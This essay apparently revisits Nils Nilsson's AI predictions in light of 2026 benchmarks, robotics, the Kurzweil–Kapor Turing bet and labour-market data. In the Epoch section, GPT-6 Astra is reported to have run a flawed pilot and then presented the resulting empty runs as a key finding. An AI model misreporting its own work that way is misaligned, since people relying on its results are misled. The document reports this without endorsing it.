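### Assistants and the office robot

CALO, a software assistant that SRI managed for the US Defense Department's research agency, was one of the few recent systems on Nilsson's closing list of AI's major accomplishments. It was meant to organize a user's files and messages, take on delegated tasks and learn from advice. SRI had already spun off a company to develop a consumer assistant, and one of the company's founders, Adam Cheyer, had been CALO's chief architect. The company released Siri as an iPhone app in February 2010, four months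 after the book came out, and Apple bought the company that April.

Siri made talking to a computer ordinary, but for years it handled a limited set of requests and learned little from its users, which made it less ambitious than CALO. In January 2026 Apple said it would use Google's Gemini models for a new version of Siri. The agents of 2025 and 2026 come much closer to the original plan for CALO, and they also fit Nilsson's 1995 idea of a habile system fairly well. An agent that has never used a particular tax program can read the instructions, try the program and correct some of its own mistakes.

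Nilsson's 1996 challenge was much harder because it required a body. He thought Stanford's STAIR project was working directly toward his robot errand-runner. STAIR never became such a robot, but ROS, a set of programs that robotics laboratories around the world now use, developed partly from its software.

Carnegie Mellon's CoBots came closest of the early robots to running the errands. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) describes how the robots traveled more than 1,000 kilometers through university buildings by late 2014, escorting visitors and carrying things. They had no arms, so they asked passersby to press the elevator buttons. This was a clever solution, but it also shows how far the robots were from doing any task that the occupants might reasonably expect.

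π*0.6 probably came closest to the whole challenge among the systems that developers had described by the end of 2025. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, developed the model, which controls robot arms and learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice. The company reported that the model made espresso drinks for thirteen hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Another company, Figure, kept humanoid robots working at a BMW factory for about eleven months, close to Nilsson's year, but their job was loading metal parts into a machine.

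Robots had managed the errands, some of the learning and nearly the duration, but separately. Physical Intelligence's engineers ran the extra training for each task, whereas the challenge was for office workers to teach the robot without the factory's help. Thirteen hours is also far less than a year.

### The Turing test bet

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil's bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open. Kapor staked $10,000, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Wanna Bet?*, so the $20,000 Nilsson reported is presumably both stakes together. The money will go to a charity the winner chooses.

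The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out in full, are demanding. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with a computer and with three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

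A committee of three appoints the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people acting for them, take two seats and choose the third member together. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A session can take place at any time, and there must be a final one in 2029.

The best evidence on how a computer would do comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released their experiment in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. Each judge chatted with a person and a language model at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes said which was the person. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform, with another 205 in a later replication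 that used fifteen-minute chats.

| System and instructions | Chat length | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no character | 5 minutes | 38% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 5 minutes | 21% |
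| GPT-5, told to play a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The character was an introverted young person who knew internet slang. The bet's rules would probably allow this, since they let candidates invent their histories, but the test would be too short. A judge who divides fifteen minutes equally between two partners spends seven and a half on the machine, and the bet gives each judge sixteen times as long. The bet's judges may also be much better at catching machines than students and paid volunteers.

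Kurzweil told a podcast in March 2025 that people would disagree for about five years over whether machines were passing the Turing test, and that by 2029 everyone would accept that they were (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025)). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of being right, in response to a question posed by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

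By then the result may not matter much. The Turing test stopped being a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from a Cambridge University AI center. Jones and Bergen's judges took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a machine could do better by seeming less capable. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" (UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*). Hayes and Ford had objected to the test on similar grounds in 1995. Jones and Bergen's results support Nilsson's decision to measure useful work instead.

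### One method or many

Nilsson wrote that no overarching theory of AI had emerged or was likely to. Nobody knew which methods future systems would use, so he wanted researchers to keep all of them on AI's "search frontier". The phrase comes from algorithms like his own A*, which keep a list of unfinished routes in case the most promising one leads nowhere. His list of about two dozen main AI processes includes backprop, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a neural network.

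That one entry now underlies nearly everything in this section. The same basic method, training a large network on a lot of data with backprop, produced the advances in speech, translation, driving and robot control. A researcher who divided their time equally among Nilsson's two dozen processes after 2012 would have spent most of it on the wrong ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computing power keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge.

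Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts its error by about 5%, if data and computing power are not the bottleneck. This measured pattern isn't a theory, because it doesn't explain why the recipe works so well or predict which abilities the next model will have. Nilsson has therefore been right about theory so far.

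His advice also made more sense in 2009 than it seems to now. Neural networks were out of fashion then, and researchers might have abandoned them if the field had supported only its favorite methods. Some of the older methods have become useful again in combination with neural networks. AlphaGo needed search, and machine proofs in mathematics now rely on formal logic.

The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function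 has real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. This tightly limits how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard estimate.

Nilsson's preface lists proving mathematical theorems among the abilities that put humans at the far end of the range of intelligence. In 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every logical step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

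## How much paid work machines can do, and how his dates look in 2026

Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of all paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. Proving theorems would count for little on that measure, because very few people do it for a living. Nobody has run the test as he wrote it. The closest substitutes are tests on samples of paid work, nearly all of it done at a computer.

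### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced GDPval, a test of AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI chose the highest-earning occupations done mostly on computers in each of nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each ending in a document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar product. To score a model, an expert in the field compares its product with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

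When OpenAI launched the test, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Two equally good professionals would each win or tie a little over half the time, so the leading models were well past parity on these tasks. Newer models have come out since, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly first, but its scores compare models with one another and don't give a win rate against people.

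The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a much harder test, made up of complete freelance projects. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Their combined price was $144,000 (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*), so the average project took a professional about 25 hours and cost $600. Human judges compare the AI's finished files with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

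When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best rate is probably higher now.

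GPT-5.5 thus scored 84.9% on one sample of paid work and 6.3% on another. Much of the gap probably comes from the software the work requires. GDPval mostly asks for office documents, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design, animation or audio programs and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

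An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety also had trouble catching such problems. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted.

Cost matters too, because Nilsson expected employers to want machines cheaper than people. The center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. A client who paid that much every time and threw away the failures would spend about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the average freelancer charged. The client would also have to work out which projects were acceptable.

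### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the fall of 2028.

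This doesn't mean that machines will be able to do every job by then. The tasks are largely software tasks, and an employee who failed half of their assignments would not keep the job for long. The Center for AI Safety also found that time horizons don't fit the Remote Labor Index, because models do no worse on projects that take people longer. They can take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly.

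Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From tasks to jobs

Even perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that machines could hold the jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the instructions, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

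To test models on something closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

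In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A beginner could make the same error, but an experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious of the number. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. However, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

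Another benchmark, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the agent must follow an organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If success each day were independent of the other days, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek about one time in six.

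On a strict reading of the employment test, machines could probably do only a few percent of jobs from start to finish in December 2026. They could do a much larger share of the individual tasks that make up people's jobs.

### What 80% of jobs would require

The dates Nilsson gave in 2012 were for machines doing about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He didn't say whether to count occupations or workers. Counting workers makes the threshold harder to reach, because many of the largest occupations involve physical work. GDPval samples about 5% of the 867 detailed occupations in the US government's standard classification.

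*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, 2020) gives a useful estimate of how much work is desk work. Dingel and Neiman used survey data on what each US occupation involves to rule out those that require things like working outdoors or operating machinery, and found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages.

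Suppose that software could do all of these jobs, a fraction d of the total, and that robots and other machines could do a fraction r of the rest. Machines reach Nilsson's threshold when

d + r(1 − d) = 0.8, or r = (0.8 − d) / (1 − d).

With d = 0.37, r is 0.68. Weighting by wages gives d = 0.46 and r = 0.63. So perfect software for desk work would let machines do 37% or 46% of paid work, and they would still have to do about two thirds of the rest, which includes nursing, cooking, cleaning and construction. Driverless vehicles wouldn't help much, because only a few percent of workers drive for a living.

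This calculation is rough. Some jobs that people can't do from home don't need a dexterous robot, since a kiosk can take a restaurant order. But Dingel and Neiman also counted teaching as work that people can do from home, which many parents would dispute after the remote schooling of 2020, so the calculation may leave too little work for robots. Poorer countries also have fewer desk jobs, so a worldwide count would leave more for robots to do.

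Robots may not lag for as long as people assume, though. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second on the company's index, ahead of systems built only to control robots. The language models are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But if the models that automate desk work are also the best at controlling robots, progress on the first 37% will speed up progress on the rest.

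### What Nilsson expected for workers

Nilsson had worried about AI's effect on jobs for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he described the view that AI was much like earlier automation and would at worst change which jobs people did. He thought this view underestimated what AI could become.

In chapter 35, Nilsson wrote that people who lost their jobs to cheap hardware and software would have to find other work or risk unemployment. He thought total output would probably rise anyway, so society would need ways to give its members "a just share of the wealth that machines create".

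Nilsson borrowed his picture of how machines take over paid work from Robin Hanson. It shows tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, on high ground. Machines do the tasks under the sea, and people and machines are equally good at those on the shore. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises. People lose the tasks it covers, but their remaining tasks become more valuable because they are needed alongside the machines' work. Automation may also create new peaks.

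Hanson thought that machines might eventually be able to do every kind of work. People could still work, but most could not live on their wages, because an employer won't pay a person $20 an hour for something that a machine does equally well for $2. Hanson expected the economy to have grown so much by then that a small part of the wealth would keep everyone comfortable. Nilsson ended the chapter's main discussion "on that optimistic note", although having enough wealth for everyone doesn't mean that anyone will share it.

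Nilsson sounded less optimistic by 2015, when he argued in *The Future of Work*, an essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard*, that "this time really is different". New jobs would appear, as they always had, but machines would be able to do many of those too. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people without much education, and wrote that automation would soon affect professionals too, including attorneys, radiologists, stockbrokers and newspaper writers. He suggested remedies including a negative income tax (government payments to people with low incomes), shorter workweeks and giving every citizen shares in the companies that own the machines, but he doubted that the American political system could manage this.

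### The case against lasting job loss

David Autor, an economist at MIT, argued the opposite the same year in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most jobs combine several kinds of task, and automating some of them makes a worker's remaining skills more valuable. In his best-known example, the number of US bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches were cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent more of their time selling loans and other services.

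Radiology also fits Autor's argument better than Nilsson's so far. In the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that US radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in the year of Nilsson's essay.

But as customers moved to online and mobile banking, the number of tellers fell below 400,000 by 2022. Autor's mechanism depends on people keeping some necessary task that machines can't do, so it explains little about what happens when no such task is left, which is the case Nilsson had in mind. Hanson's picture also implies that many workers will do well until then, because the tasks machines still can't do become more valuable. A healthy labor market in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against Nilsson.

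### What had happened by late 2026

The labor market had changed in places but not overall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs of economic transformation, seven of which showed no evidence of it as of May. Employment trends correlated with AI use where people used it to automate tasks, but not where they used it for assistance. An earlier paper from the lab, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), had found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to fire experienced staff, in which case total employment would be slow to show the effect.

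Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. US employers typically lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people every month, so this would be around 1% of the total over six months. The count leaves out cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, and includes any that they blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

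Nilsson's prediction that output would rise is hard to confirm so far. Hong and colleagues point out that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest this is because a person still has to evaluate work that falls short of the full standard and fix each mistake.

### His dates beside newer forecasts

Nilsson gave a 10% chance of reaching his 80% threshold by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Newer forecasts define the milestone in very different ways.

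*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected answers from 2,778 people in late 2023. It asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. Respondents put the second 69 years later, although the two should arrive at about the same time, since a machine that can do every task can do every job made of those tasks. People evidently give much later dates when they think about whole occupations, as Nilsson did.

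The survey is also badly out of date. Between 2022 and 2023, its median date for the first milestone moved from 2060 to 2047. Most of the progress in agents came after that.

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. During 2025 their median date was in the early 2030s. The model car makes this forecast more relevant to Nilsson's milestone than one based on a purely intellectual test, but assembling a model car requires much less than doing two thirds of physical jobs.

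The most aggressive forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes scenarios about fast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI progress. At that point, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI ones with the best people in the world. As recently as August, the most bullish member of the group gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group changed its forecast largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast could easily change again.

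| Forecast | Milestone | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2012 | About 80% of jobs, as well as people or better | 2030 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | General AI, including assembling a model car | – | Early 2030s |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | – | 2027 |

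For desk work alone, Nilsson's dates now look late. Models already beat professionals on most well-specified office tasks, and the best automation rate for freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year. The models still lack judgment and reliability, but fixing that is unlikely to take until 2050.

If the milestone is machines being able to do 80% of all jobs, counted by workers, his 10% chance by 2030 still looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low. Machines would have to learn most physical jobs in about four years, which is unlikely unless automated research greatly speeds up robotics. His 50% date of 2050 looks late on this definition too, because it gives robotics another 24 years to improve. That date would be much easier to defend if the milestone were machines actually holding 80% of jobs, because companies would also have to build millions of robots and persuade hospitals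 to use them.
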